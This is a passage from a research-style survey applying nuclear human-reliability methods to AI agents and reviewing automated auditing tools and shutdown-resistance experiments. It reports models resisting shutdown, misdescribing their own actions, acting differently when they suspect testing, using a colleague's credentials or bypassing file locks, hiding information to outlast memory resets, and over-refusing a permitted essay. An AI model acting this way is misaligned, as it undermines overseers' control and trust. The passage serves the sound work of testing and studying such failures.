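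*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which automatically generates test scenarios for agents, gives a rough idea of the mix of errors in tests. It analyses 170 unsafe runs by 12 models and attributes 143 of them to four main causes. Misinterpretation of context (29 runs) is close to a false belief, and poor reasoning about consequences (26) is closer to a bad trade-off. Weak reasoning about authority (48) could be either, since an agent may wrongly think it has permission or may know it doesn't and go ahead anyway. In the remaining 40 of the 143 runs, the agent gave in to pressure from an attacker. Nuclear crews do not normally receive forged procedures during an accident, so analysts studying AI agents have to add planted instructions to the usual list of deviations. None of the four causes requires an unintended goal, but someone reading a run's record could easily mistake a concealed goal for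 one of them.

ATHEANA is well suited to finding errors caused by false beliefs. Its analysts assume that the operator wants what is good for the plant, and they vary the evidence until a sensible person would draw the wrong conclusion. The agent in the first version of the example is like that operator. Its nominal scenario is safe, but a deviation from that scenario misleads it. Better evidence would correct the agent's mistake, so the search leads directly to a remedy.

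ATHEANA handles bad trade-offs only in part. Its lists include double binds and trade-offs, so analysts can find situations that force a choice, such as the late instruction, but they have no good way to predict which choice the operator will make. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards raised this objection in 1999, and it is more serious for an agent. Members of a crew share a profession and a personal interest in keeping the plant intact. An agent's priorities come from training that the analyst usually can't inspect, and rewording an instruction may shift them. One advantage with an agent is that its behaviour specification may state which goal comes first. If it doesn't, analysts must ask the developers to decide whether the deletion would be wrong before calling it an unsafe action.

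The method can miss unintended goals because it assumes that the nominal scenario is fairly safe. Analysts identify an error-forcing context by comparing P(U | C), the probability of the unsafe action in that context, with P(U | N), its probability in the nominal scenario. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent with the clean-record goal destroys evidence in 30% of ordinary runs and 33% of runs with a misleading label. The label makes little difference, so the analyst finds no error-forcing context, although the agent is dangerous even in ordinary runs.

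The agent might instead wait for an opportunity, such as a night when the server's activity log is switched off. P(U | C) would then be much larger than P(U | N), so the context would formally meet the definition. An analyst following the usual screening questions would probably still reject it, because a missing log seems unlikely to cause a mistake. It does not confuse the agent, overload it or hide the server's state.

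An accurate label would save the orders from an agent with a false belief. But better information can also make matters worse when an agent has an unintended goal. For example, accurately telling the agent that nobody is watching could help it act on that goal.

Analysts can partly fix this by applying the guide words to oversight as well as to the task. For example, the log might record only part of what the agent does, or the reviewer might look at it late. For each case, and for the nominal scenario, they would ask what an agent with a particular unwanted goal could gain. But they have to imagine the goal first, and nobody can write a complete list of the goals that training might have produced by accident, whereas a plant has a short list of safety functions. Checking whether an agent has such a goal requires different tests, which compare its behaviour when the suspected motive is present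 and when it is absent.

### Whether an agent has a nominal scenario

A nuclear plant has a fixed design, and its owners have analysed how it should behave in many kinds of accident. A general-purpose agent may write software and book travel on the same day, using different tools for each, and its developer may replace the underlying model overnight. Without a normal course of events for comparison, analysts can't search for departures.

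The usual reply is that a specified deployment does have a normal course. The disk-cleaning agent performs one task on one server, and a month of logs would show how the task usually goes. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, similarly argues that engineers can test an AI controller that keeps a tank in a nuclear plant at the right level, if its inputs and outputs are limited. He is much less confident about large language models, which most current agents use. Answering correctly 94% of the time may be good enough elsewhere, but he says nuclear process control requires failure rates of around 10⁻⁶.

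Fixing the deployment can exclude risks from the analysis. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who need to show that a system is safe may choose a convenient context, narrower than the one in which it will operate. The warning concerns safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, but it applies equally to a nominal scenario.

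The reply works if the agent's permissions match its job description. If its account can delete files only in a few named directories on one server, analysts can describe its normal runs and search for deviations. If the account can also reach the payroll system, that system belongs in the analysis too. Analysts would do better to set the boundary by what the agent can reach than by what its owner expects it to do. They also need to repeat the study of the agent's habits after each change of model, because a new model is effectively a new operator, even on the same server.

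For an assistant with broad access and no fixed task, the objection largely stands. Analysts could describe nominal scenarios for its most common jobs, but the search would not cover unusual requests, which may lead to some of the most dangerous situations.

### Starting from control actions or from the system's powers

Other hazard analysis methods, such as Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), do not need a nominal scenario. STPA is widely used in aviation and other high-hazard industries. Its analysts treat an accident as a failure of control, where the controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent.

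Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applies its four stages to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company. The first stage is to define the system, the losses to avoid and the hazards that could cause them. The second is to map who controls what, including the feedback each controller receives. In the third, the analyst asks of every control action whether a hazard would arise if the controller

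- does not take it,
- takes it,
- takes it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or
- continues it for too long or stops too soon.

In the last stage, the analyst works out what could cause each unsafe control action.

Applying the questions to the disk-space example quickly produces several hazards. The agent might delete nothing, so the backup fails. It might delete the live database, or delete a real test copy before an engineer has finished with it. It might also keep deleting after it has freed enough space. To find these hazards, the analyst needs to know only that the agent can issue a delete command. In this respect STPA resembles CESA, the Swiss search that starts from required actions.

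Analysts identify the reasons in the fourth stage. One is a false belief, which STPA treats as a flaw in the controller's "process model", its internal picture of what it controls. Conflicting goals are another cause. In one of Mylius's scenarios, staff detect an attempt to steal data but delay shutting the agent down because the company wants the research finished. Mylius also considers unintended goals, because he treats the agent's trustworthiness as unknown. For example, an agent might hide information in files it is allowed to edit, so that the information survives when the company resets the agent's memory.

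STPA therefore covers all three kinds of coherent wrong action, but it helps analysts less than ATHEANA does in judging how convincing a false belief would be. ATHEANA's analysts ask what the operator would see next and whether it would change his mind. An analyst using only STPA's four questions would not have found that an incomplete connection list is more dangerous than a missing one, because a missing list might prompt the agent to look elsewhere.

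Mylius sets the scope of his analysis the way the defenders of ATHEANA would. His agent can read and write a code repository and browse the web, the threat is that it sends sensitive code outside the company, and he treats the internet as outside the system. He argues that STPA can reveal causes that unstructured discussion would miss. The evidence is limited, because he compares his results with an outline of a safety case that was never meant to be exhaustive, and he did not study a real deployment. He recommends a trial with a developer's own information. In an earlier trial at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and correcting them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but that study concerned the reliability of Google's services.

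*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also applies STPA to AI. Among other control actions, it examines a software engineer's command to shut down a running model. The engineer might give the command too late, after the model has refused several others, or while the model is working normally. Both are errors by a person controlling an AI system. Analysts who want to find the agent's own errors have to list the agent as a controller, as Mylius does.

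Wisakanto and colleagues start even earlier, by sampling hazards across four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its "affordances" (the access and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society it could affect. For each aspect, the assessor holds the others constant and asks what harm would become possible if this one reached its highest plausible level. For the disk-cleaning agent, an obvious choice is its permission to delete, and the assessor would ask what the agent could destroy with the widest access the company might plausibly give it.

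Assessors then trace causes forwards from an aspect to a harm and backwards from a harm to its origins. In the example, working backwards from "the company loses six weeks of orders" would be a good way to find the shared fault, because the harm requires both a deletion and a missing backup, and the wrong name causes both.

Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish harm caused by incompetence, where a system tries and fails to do what people want, from harm caused by competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Harm from a false belief about the database is the first kind, and harm from an unintended goal is the second. A bad trade-off can involve both, as when an agent plans well but overlooks a side effect. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harms from competence to be larger and harder to predict, partly because accuracy tests do not reveal them. ATHEANA has no equivalent category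 because its users do not expect operators to deliberately use their skill to damage a plant.

They deliberately favour breadth over depth, and prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This suits a general-purpose agent, but it gives the assessor only a broad hazard, such as "destroys important data", and no specific situation in which a sensible agent would do it. A team could use their method to decide which of an agent's powers deserve attention, use STPA to list the harmful ways of using each, and run the deviation search only on the few that could look right to the agent.

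### Human reliability methods and AI in 2026

No published work from 2026 appears to apply ATHEANA or a similar method to an AI agent in the operator's place. The nearest work mostly uses AI to analyze human reliability. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) simulates a control-room crew with several AI models so that analysts can study how crew members affect one another. Its claim that established methods all take the single operator as the unit of analysis overlooks EDF's MERMOS. *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers AI models as assistants to the analyst, and warns that without constraints they make unsupported assumptions about the plant and produce plausible numbers that nobody has reviewed. Anyone who uses one model to generate deviation scenarios for another should expect the same problems.

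Human Reliability, a consultancy, says that SHERPA, an older method for predicting human error, has always allowed analysts to include non-human agents. The consultancy is mainly concerned with people who must take over suddenly from automation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) deals with agents themselves, but after something has gone wrong. It recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools for investigators. The same records would help a team describe the nominal scenario and identify an agent's habits before an accident.

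Bye asks whether analysts can examine the AI part of a system alone or must treat people and AI as one system. For the disk-cleaning agent, they would need to include the people. The engineers who left the wrong name on the database helped create the context, and the outcome may depend on whether the database's owner answers a message at one in the morning.

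## Running the search on current AI models

Researchers have developed several methods for finding situations that lead AI models to act wrongly, and have automated much of the work. They don't use ATHEANA's vocabulary, but most of their methods carry out one or two of its steps. The methods differ mainly in whether the search starts from a written scenario, a behaviour, a conflict between two values, or a record of real work.

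### Scenarios written by people

The simplest approach is to write a scenario and see what the model does. Anthropic runs "agentic misalignment" tests, which put a model in a difficult or high-stakes simulated situation, often over many turns. Its researchers want to know the most worrying things a model might try if it had the opportunity. In ATHEANA's terms, they estimate P(U | C) and set aside how often the context occurs.

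Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a set of tests that comes close to a search for error-forcing contexts. The researchers made each model an autonomous agent in a fictional organisation and gave it a routine task, such as summarising documents for a meeting. They hid evidence of the organisation's wrongdoing deep in the files. The unsafe action was for the agent to report the organisation on its own initiative. Anthropic considers this generally inappropriate for current models, because they often see only part of a situation or misunderstand it, and they could leak private information. But an agent that has been given the goal to "prioritize patient wellbeing" and believes patients are being harmed has a coherent reason to report the organisation.

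After reading transcripts from one model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, the researchers picked out four factors that might matter and varied them across several models.

| Factor | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|
| The agent's role | Agents working alone towards a goal that conflicted with the wrongdoing reported it much more often. Agents that answered to a user usually told the user |
| Involvement of senior managers | Agents contacted outside authorities only when managers were clearly implicated, and otherwise preferred to raise the matter internally |
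| Dramatic hints, such as a note that the regulator must not find out | A measurable effect on only two models |
| Whether anything wrong had happened | Agents reported harmless conduct less often, but some still reported it |

As in the relief valve test at Halden, varying one factor at a time shows which part of the context leads to the action.

In one of the harmless cases, a company was dumping clean water into the ocean. According to the files, this was safe, but they also included messages about keeping it "under wraps". Some models tried to report the company anyway. Anthropic thinks they may have been playing a part in what they took to be a story. ATHEANA's account of operators who match a pattern to a familiar cause would predict the same result, since the messages look like those in a real cover-up. The test can't distinguish these explanations, which call for different remedies.

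### Petri: an auditor model plays the plant

Researchers can write and run only so many tests by hand. Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing tool, hands most of the labour to an auditor model, an AI model that invents and runs test situations for another model (the "target"). One round goes as follows:

1. A researcher writes a "seed instruction", a short description of the situation and of what to test.
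2. The auditor fills in the details and plays everything the target deals with, including the users, the files and the outputs of its tools.
3. If an approach leads nowhere, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another.
4. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 36 scales, such as deception of the user.
5. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most interesting scores and revises the seed.

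Petri's first release, in October 2025, tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the count to 181. Two auditors ran every seed on each target and three judges scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per target. Newer models mostly did better than their predecessors, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out because it often took actions nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on what the seeds contain.

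A third version of Petri separates the auditor and the target so that users can modify each independently. Anthropic has also handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will see the tool's results as neutral. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the move in May.

Petri fills the roles of a training simulator and its instructor, but it does little of the deviation search. Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations once a person had supplied one, so the person who writes the seed still has to think of the context. Guide words would suit this division of labour well, because a researcher could write one ordinary seed and have the auditor produce its "late", "partial" and "reversed" versions.

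The auditor can also spoil a test by steering the target. In some early whistleblowing runs, the target told the user about its concerns and waited for instructions, and the auditor then asked leading questions such as "Are there any authorities that should know?" A target that reported the organisation after such a hint was following an instruction, so its report was weak evidence of what it would have done alone. Some auditors also made more basic errors. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts.

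Anthropic studied the judges' errors by having five models score the same transcripts. One of them, o4-mini, tended to give either a 1 or a 10 and underrated worrying transcripts. GPT-5 was more lenient than the other judges towards three OpenAI models, including itself. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, its two sets of scores typically had a correlation of only 0.75 to 0.85. These comparisons would not reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

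### Bloom: many scenarios for one behaviour

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that starts from the unsafe action. A researcher describes a behaviour and may add sample transcripts. One model works out what the behaviour involves and how it might arise, then writes many different scenarios that could produce it. An auditor runs them, and a judge scores how strongly the target showed the behaviour. The main result is the "elicitation rate", the share of runs that score at least 7 out of 10.

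Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models: going along with a user's delusions, carrying out long-term sabotage on instruction, trying to preserve themselves, and favouring themselves when judging between options. They ran three sets of 100 scenarios for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 runs in all. The rates of these behaviours usually varied little between sets.

They also checked whether Bloom could detect behaviours they knew were there. They instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, hid those instructions from the auditor and the judge, and compared the results with those from the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the model showed just as often without the instructions.

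This is a good test of measurement but a weaker test of discovery, because Bloom's users had specified what to look for, and an analyst searching a plant has no such description. *AuditBench* (2026) is closer to the analyst's situation because it tests investigators on models with hidden behaviours. It runs an investigator agent 16 times for each combination of target and tools, so that one lucky run does not decide the result.

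Gupta and colleagues compared the scores of 11 possible judges with human scores on 40 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. The researchers had refined the judging instructions using mistakes these two models made, so their correlations are probably somewhat inflated. Agreement with the human scores was best at the top and bottom of the scale, which matters most for a measure that counts only high scores.

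When the team ran each of 50 scenarios five times, some reliably produced the behaviour and others reliably did not. Scenarios with middling averages were unstable, and small differences in the conversation could change the result. This is partly arithmetic, since a scenario that averages close to 1 or 10 on a ten-point scale has little room to vary. The pattern is still useful for screening, because one run of an unstable scenario is weak evidence of how it usually scores.

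Results also depend on the auditor. In one comparison, GPT-5 as auditor produced a gap of about one point between a model with a planted quirk and the ordinary model, while other auditors produced gaps of about six. So a low rate may only mean that the auditor was bad at eliciting the behaviour. ATHEANA has the same weakness, since a team that finds no error-forcing context may have missed one.

### Investigator models: working backwards from the response

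An auditor works from written instructions. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the AI research lab Transluce, instead train a model to do the search. Their "investigator" receives a description of a response and must write a prompt that makes the target model give it.

Training begins with ordinary prompts. The researchers record the target's responses and train the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. The investigator then proposes several prompts for a response they want, and they reward the ones that make that response more likely. They repeat this step while penalising prompts like those it has already found. The full objective, averaged over many prompts and responses, is

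score = log P(response | prompt) + β₁ × diversity − β₂ × unnaturalness,

where diversity measures how varied the investigator's prompts are, unnaturalness is −log P(prompt) according to the target model, and β₁ and β₂ set the weight of each.

The last two terms are there because a search that rewards only success can settle on uninformative strategies. In some runs without the penalty for repeating a strategy, the investigator learned mostly to write "repeat after me" followed by the text the researchers wanted. The target complied, which counted as success but showed only that the target can copy a sentence. With the penalty, the investigator found other strategies, such as opening with a heading or a summary that leads naturally to the response.

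The researchers tried to get Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, to produce 3,600 false statements based on common misconceptions and 3,804 disturbed patterns of behaviour taken from a psychiatric manual. With up to 25 prompts per item, the investigator succeeded for 85% of the misconceptions and 81% of the disturbed behaviours. These figures show that a suitable prompt often exists. They are not failure rates, because a success rate of about 7% per attempt would be enough to reach 85% if every item were equally hard and the attempts were independent.

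One misconception was that the colour red makes bulls angry. The investigator asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull, and the target replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the animal's instinct to attack. This resembles a garden path in a control room, because the question makes the wrong answer seem natural. Another misconception was that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt was a dramatic first-person account of being bitten, and the target explained how an enzyme in the saliva alters the victim's DNA, though it may only have been continuing a horror story.

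A human reader might reject the vampire case as a false positive. The automatic check used the same small model as the target, so it could share the target's misconceptions.

Like MERMOS analysts, the investigator works backwards from a failure. But its search covers only single prompts and responses, so it has no step for asking why the target would not reconsider.

### Conflicts between values

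In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) search for situations that force a model to choose between two values, and use them to find problems in a developer's behaviour specification.

The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had shown in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Three models then wrote requests that an AI model could not answer while fully satisfying both values in a pair, along with variants in which the user clearly favours one value. In one example, a user who will address the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph without caveats promising that a move to cloud computing will cut costs by 50%. The user's instructions conflict with the company's interests, and the deadline adds pressure. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the main analysis used about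 300,000 that differed sufficiently from one another.

Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 6 for how far it favoured each of the two values. The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one to measure disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, a threshold that would just be reached if six answers scored 5 and six scored 2. Most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios.

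Zhang and colleagues reasoned that models trained on a clear specification should behave alike, so disagreement may indicate a gap or contradiction in the specification. They tested this on five OpenAI models and OpenAI's published specification, using three other models as judges. In 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, the judges found a violation or an unclear case in all five models' answers. The rate was 5.1% in scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. It ranged from 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% in those with the most.

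Some of these scenarios had no fully acceptable answer. For example, the specification tells models to assume that users have good intentions, but it also restricts information that could be dangerous. The two rules conflict when a researcher asks for such information. Stating in the specification which rule takes priority could remove the conflict.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judges. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa across all of them was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The 9.7% figure comes from a majority vote, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. Zhang and colleagues treat the judges' disagreements as further evidence that the specification is unclear, and they found that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of it. But if the specification is that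 unclear, it is also hard to say how many answers violated it.

A search for disagreement between models can't find a mistake that they all make. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found this case by checking the answers against the specification, since the models' scores barely differed. They also took the values for their search from conversations with another company's models, so the search may miss conflicts between OpenAI's rules that rarely came up in those conversations.

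### Starting from real work

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, come closest to ATHEANA's practice of describing a nominal scenario and then changing it. They study "overeagerness", in which an agent takes surprising and sometimes reckless actions while trying to achieve what the user wants. The agent's goal is sound, as the Three Mile Island crew's was, but the agent misjudges what it is allowed to do or weighs that goal badly against others.

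The study used 100 real sessions between people and a coding agent. For each session, a model chose a natural stopping point, and an auditor continued from there for up to three exchanges. The auditor played the user, wrote the tool outputs, and steered the session towards one of three situations.

| Situation | Unsafe action | Model that took it most often |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Making changes that nobody requested | Kimi K3 |
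| The agent's own login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| The file that the agent has to edit is locked | Getting around the lock | GPT-5.6 Terra |

With three models, this gave 900 audits. The rate of the unsafe action ranged from 1% to 94% across models and situations, and its order of magnitude depended mostly on the situation. For example, the models used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6 sessions out of 100. By contrast, the three models all averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a general 1-to-10 scale of overreach, and about seven in ten audits received the lowest score. An average over many situations would have hidden the few that cause trouble, just as a single error rate for a control-room task does.

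Lim and Neo then added an explicit rule against bypassing file protections to the project's instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 sometimes continued. The first two may have believed that the action was allowed, in which case the rule corrected that belief. Kimi K3 had the rule and sometimes went ahead anyway, which looks more like a bad trade-off, although it may also have given the rule too little attention. Adding a rule like this is an easy way to separate false beliefs from other causes.

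### Keeping the situations plausible

A search that rewards only bad behaviour drifts towards contrived situations. The investigator's "repeat after me" prompts are an extreme case. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the same drift in Petri. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, let it explore several versions of the conversation, and picked the one with the most worrying behaviour. The chosen conversations scored higher for bad behaviour than audits that used similar computing power to improve realism, but they were much less realistic. ATHEANA teams make a similar mistake when they add coincidences until failure is certain.

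Contrived situations also encourage evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and the model may then behave differently.

Anthropic distinguishes two sources of such suspicion. Some clues are part of the task itself, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, and removing them would remove what is being tested. Others come from carelessly built scenarios, such as an implausible user or tool outputs that contradict each other. In Petri 2.0, a separate model checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that look implausible. Anthropic also rewrote many seeds with more concrete detail. On Claude models, these two changes together cut stated suspicion of being tested by a median of 47.3%.

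One of the two main ways researchers score realism is to have a judge look for places where the target says it suspects a test. This gives a lower limit on how often the target suspects a test, because it may suspect one without saying so. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose their judges, and found that a judge matched the human labels better when it scored one quality at a time.

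The other measure is the "realism win rate". A model compares an audit with a transcript of real use and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so audits that it could not distinguish from real use would score about 50%. Because the model is prompted to consider realism, this probably gives something close to an upper limit on its awareness of being tested in an ordinary audit.

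Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the win rate by making candidate moves compete in each of the auditor's turns. The auditor drafts several moves, a copy of the target criticises them, and the auditor revises them. The copy then compares the revised moves in pairs and keeps the one that looks most like real use.

| Target | Ordinary Petri | With the competition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
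| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

In coding tasks, they also placed the target inside the software that people use to run coding agents, so that its standing instructions and tools were real. This raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but no other model they tested got above 3% with this change alone.

Lim and Neo report much better scores. Their continued sessions had a win rate of 0.42, compared with 0.43 for the original sessions and 0.29 for audits that Petri built from scratch. The target seemed unsure whether the situation was real in 5 of the 900 audits, and it never said outright that it was a test. The two studies used different targets and real transcripts, so their win rates aren't directly comparable. The judge in Lim and Neo's study also read the genuine part of each session together with the continuation. This was by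 design, but it means the score partly reflects text the auditor did not write.

More realistic audits change which errors the search finds. In ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's worrying behaviour was drastic, unrequested action such as emailing a regulator, typically when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to drop the matter, and nobody to turn to. The more realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through the proper channels instead. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse in the more realistic audits. It often refused when an audit made the harm explicit, but went along with harm that a plausible superior had placed inside routine work, in many cases after noting the problem in its reasoning. A search based only on the ordinary audits would have led to a doubtful concern about GPT-5.5 and missed a real weakness in Sonnet 4.6.

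More realistic scenarios can also lower the rate of bad behaviour because models miss the opportunities for it. Anthropic's changes to Petri placed opportunities for wrongdoing later in the conversation, among ordinary material, and some models didn't notice them. In the four-stage account of an operator's response, these models failed at the detection stage, so the lower rate is little evidence of what they would do after noticing an opportunity.

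Realism scores cover only part of ATHEANA's screening, because a convincing transcript can still describe a coincidence that rarely happens. Deployment records are the obvious place to check how often such coincidences occur.

### Which parts of the nuclear search the methods perform

| Method | Starting point | Closest step in ATHEANA |
|---|---|---|
| Varying one factor by hand | A scenario and a suspected influence | Judging how strongly each factor pushes towards the action |
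| Petri | A written seed | Simulator trials, with some variation of the scenario |
| Bloom | A described behaviour | Looking for contexts that match a chosen unsafe action |
| Investigator models | A wanted response | The same search, without a screen for likelihood |
| Specification stress tests | A pair of values | Looking for double binds and conflicting directions |
| Continuation audits | A real session | Departing from a nominal scenario |

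The clearest advantage over the nuclear search is that analysts can run many more trials. If none of 14 crews fails a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After a thousand runs without a failure, that limit drops to 0.3%. Analysts can therefore estimate the probability of the action in a given context from the runs instead of relying on an expert's guess. But the limit applies only to the scenario they ran, so a limit found with one misleading label doesn't apply to a different label.

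The methods cover recovery much less than ATHEANA does. Bloom's auditor ends a run once the behaviour appears, the investigator models examine a single response, and the continued sessions end after at most three exchanges. An agent that deletes a file and restores it a minute later could look the same in these tests as one that never notices the mistake. Researchers could fix this fairly easily by letting the run continue and adding evidence of the mistake.

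Most of these searches also start from a behaviour or conflict that someone has already thought of, so they can miss motives that nobody anticipated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. It concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A team looking only for cheating might have kept the answers out of reach and thought the test secure.

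## Checking whether the AI acted for the reasons it appears to have

A search can find a context in which a model often takes a harmful action, but it doesn't show why. The remedy depends on the reason. A model that misunderstood an instruction needs a clearer one, but a model that understood the instruction and disobeyed it may disobey the clearer one too.

Researchers can test a proposed reason by changing one feature of the context, keeping the rest the same, and comparing how often the action occurs. The relief valve test at Halden was a comparison of this kind. Researchers should write down beforehand what each reason predicts, because people can make almost any result fit a favourite explanation afterwards.

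### A two-by-two example

Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new system. Halfway through, an engineer writes, "Please hold off on further changes." In 60% of test runs, the agent carries on. It may have misread "further changes" as meaning changes after the current job. Or it may have understood the message and carried on to protect its goal of finishing the job.

The researchers vary the message and what is lost by stopping. The message is either the vague one or "Stop now, including the job you are running." Stopping either loses the job, because the system discards unfinished work at midnight, or loses nothing, because the job resumes in the morning. They run each of the four combinations 200 times.

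If the agent misread the message, the clear wording should lower the rate and the cost of stopping should hardly matter. If it was protecting its goal, removing the cost should lower the rate and the wording should hardly matter. Here are some invented results, showing how often the agent carries on:

| | Stopping loses the job | Stopping loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Vague message | 60% | 56% |
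| Clear message | 6% | 4% |

On average, the clear message lowers the rate by 53 percentage points, from 58% to 5%. Removing the cost lowers it by only 3 points, from 33% to 30%, which could easily be due to chance. So the agent misread the message. If the top right figure had been 8% and the bottom left 55%, the researchers would have concluded that the agent was protecting its goal.

The rate might also be high only in the top left. The agent would then need both an unclear message and something to lose before it acted this way, as when a person reads a vague rule in the way that suits him. Researchers need all four versions to see that both factors matter, because they would call this a misreading if they varied only the wording, and goal protection if they varied only what the agent had to lose.

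The example has a flaw that also affects real experiments. "Stop now" is both clearer and more forceful than the original message, so it might persuade an agent that had understood the original and ignored it. A fifth version, as clear as "Stop now" but mildly worded, would help separate the effect of clarity from the effect of force.

### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research, a group that works on keeping AI under human control, reported in 2025 that some models resist being shut down. The models had to solve a series of maths problems, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, they saw a notice that the next request would shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises Palisade's results for 13 models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of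 runs.

This looks like self-preservation, but the models also had a task to finish, and a model that shuts down can't finish it.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2025) describes a similar test at Google DeepMind, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team read the model's written reasoning and found uncertainty about whether the maths problems or the shutdown took priority. They then changed the instructions to test whether this uncertainty caused the model's behaviour, running each version 1,000 times.

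| Version | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Original instructions, which do not mention shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning that a shutdown notice may come, and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions, and the model should keep requesting problems | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and replace it with a newer one | 100% |
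| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The models o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with about 500 runs of each. The DeepMind team counted a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately. A model that looked around first and then complied counted as a failure, so the 93% failure rate in the first row isn't comparable with Palisade's figures.

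These results cover three of the four combinations of clear or unclear instructions and a finished or unfinished task. Gemini rarely complied when its instructions were unclear and its task was unfinished, and removing either condition removed the failures. This suggests that both conditions matter, and that ambiguity is only part of the explanation. In the discussion of the post, the DeepMind side also attributed the behaviour to pursuit of the user's goal combined with unclear instructions about conflicts.

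The version with the replacement model is the best evidence against a survival motive, because a model that valued its survival should have resisted more. But that version still included the instruction to prioritize shutdown, which could have overridden a weak survival motive, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge. A more sensitive test would be to threaten the model with replacement after it had finished its task, without telling it what to prioritize.

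The clarified message also made two changes at once, setting the priority and telling the model to keep requesting problems. The team added the second instruction because Gemini sometimes did nothing, apparently thinking this was how to accept the shutdown. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from correcting that mistake.

Palisade also tried clearer instructions but could not eliminate the resistance. In Thorstad's account, an instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut it to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that this applied even if it interfered with the current task, but fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own version of the test, where they worked less well than the team's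 own. In February 2026, Palisade reported a similar demonstration on a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown again reduced the resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

Grok 4's behavior is the hardest to explain by ambiguous instructions. Its instructions covered exactly the conflict it faced, and it still resisted in 67% of runs. That looks more like a bad trade-off than a misreading. Thorstad warns against concluding much from a single task in which resistance harmed nobody, especially when the problem lay largely with one of the 13 models.

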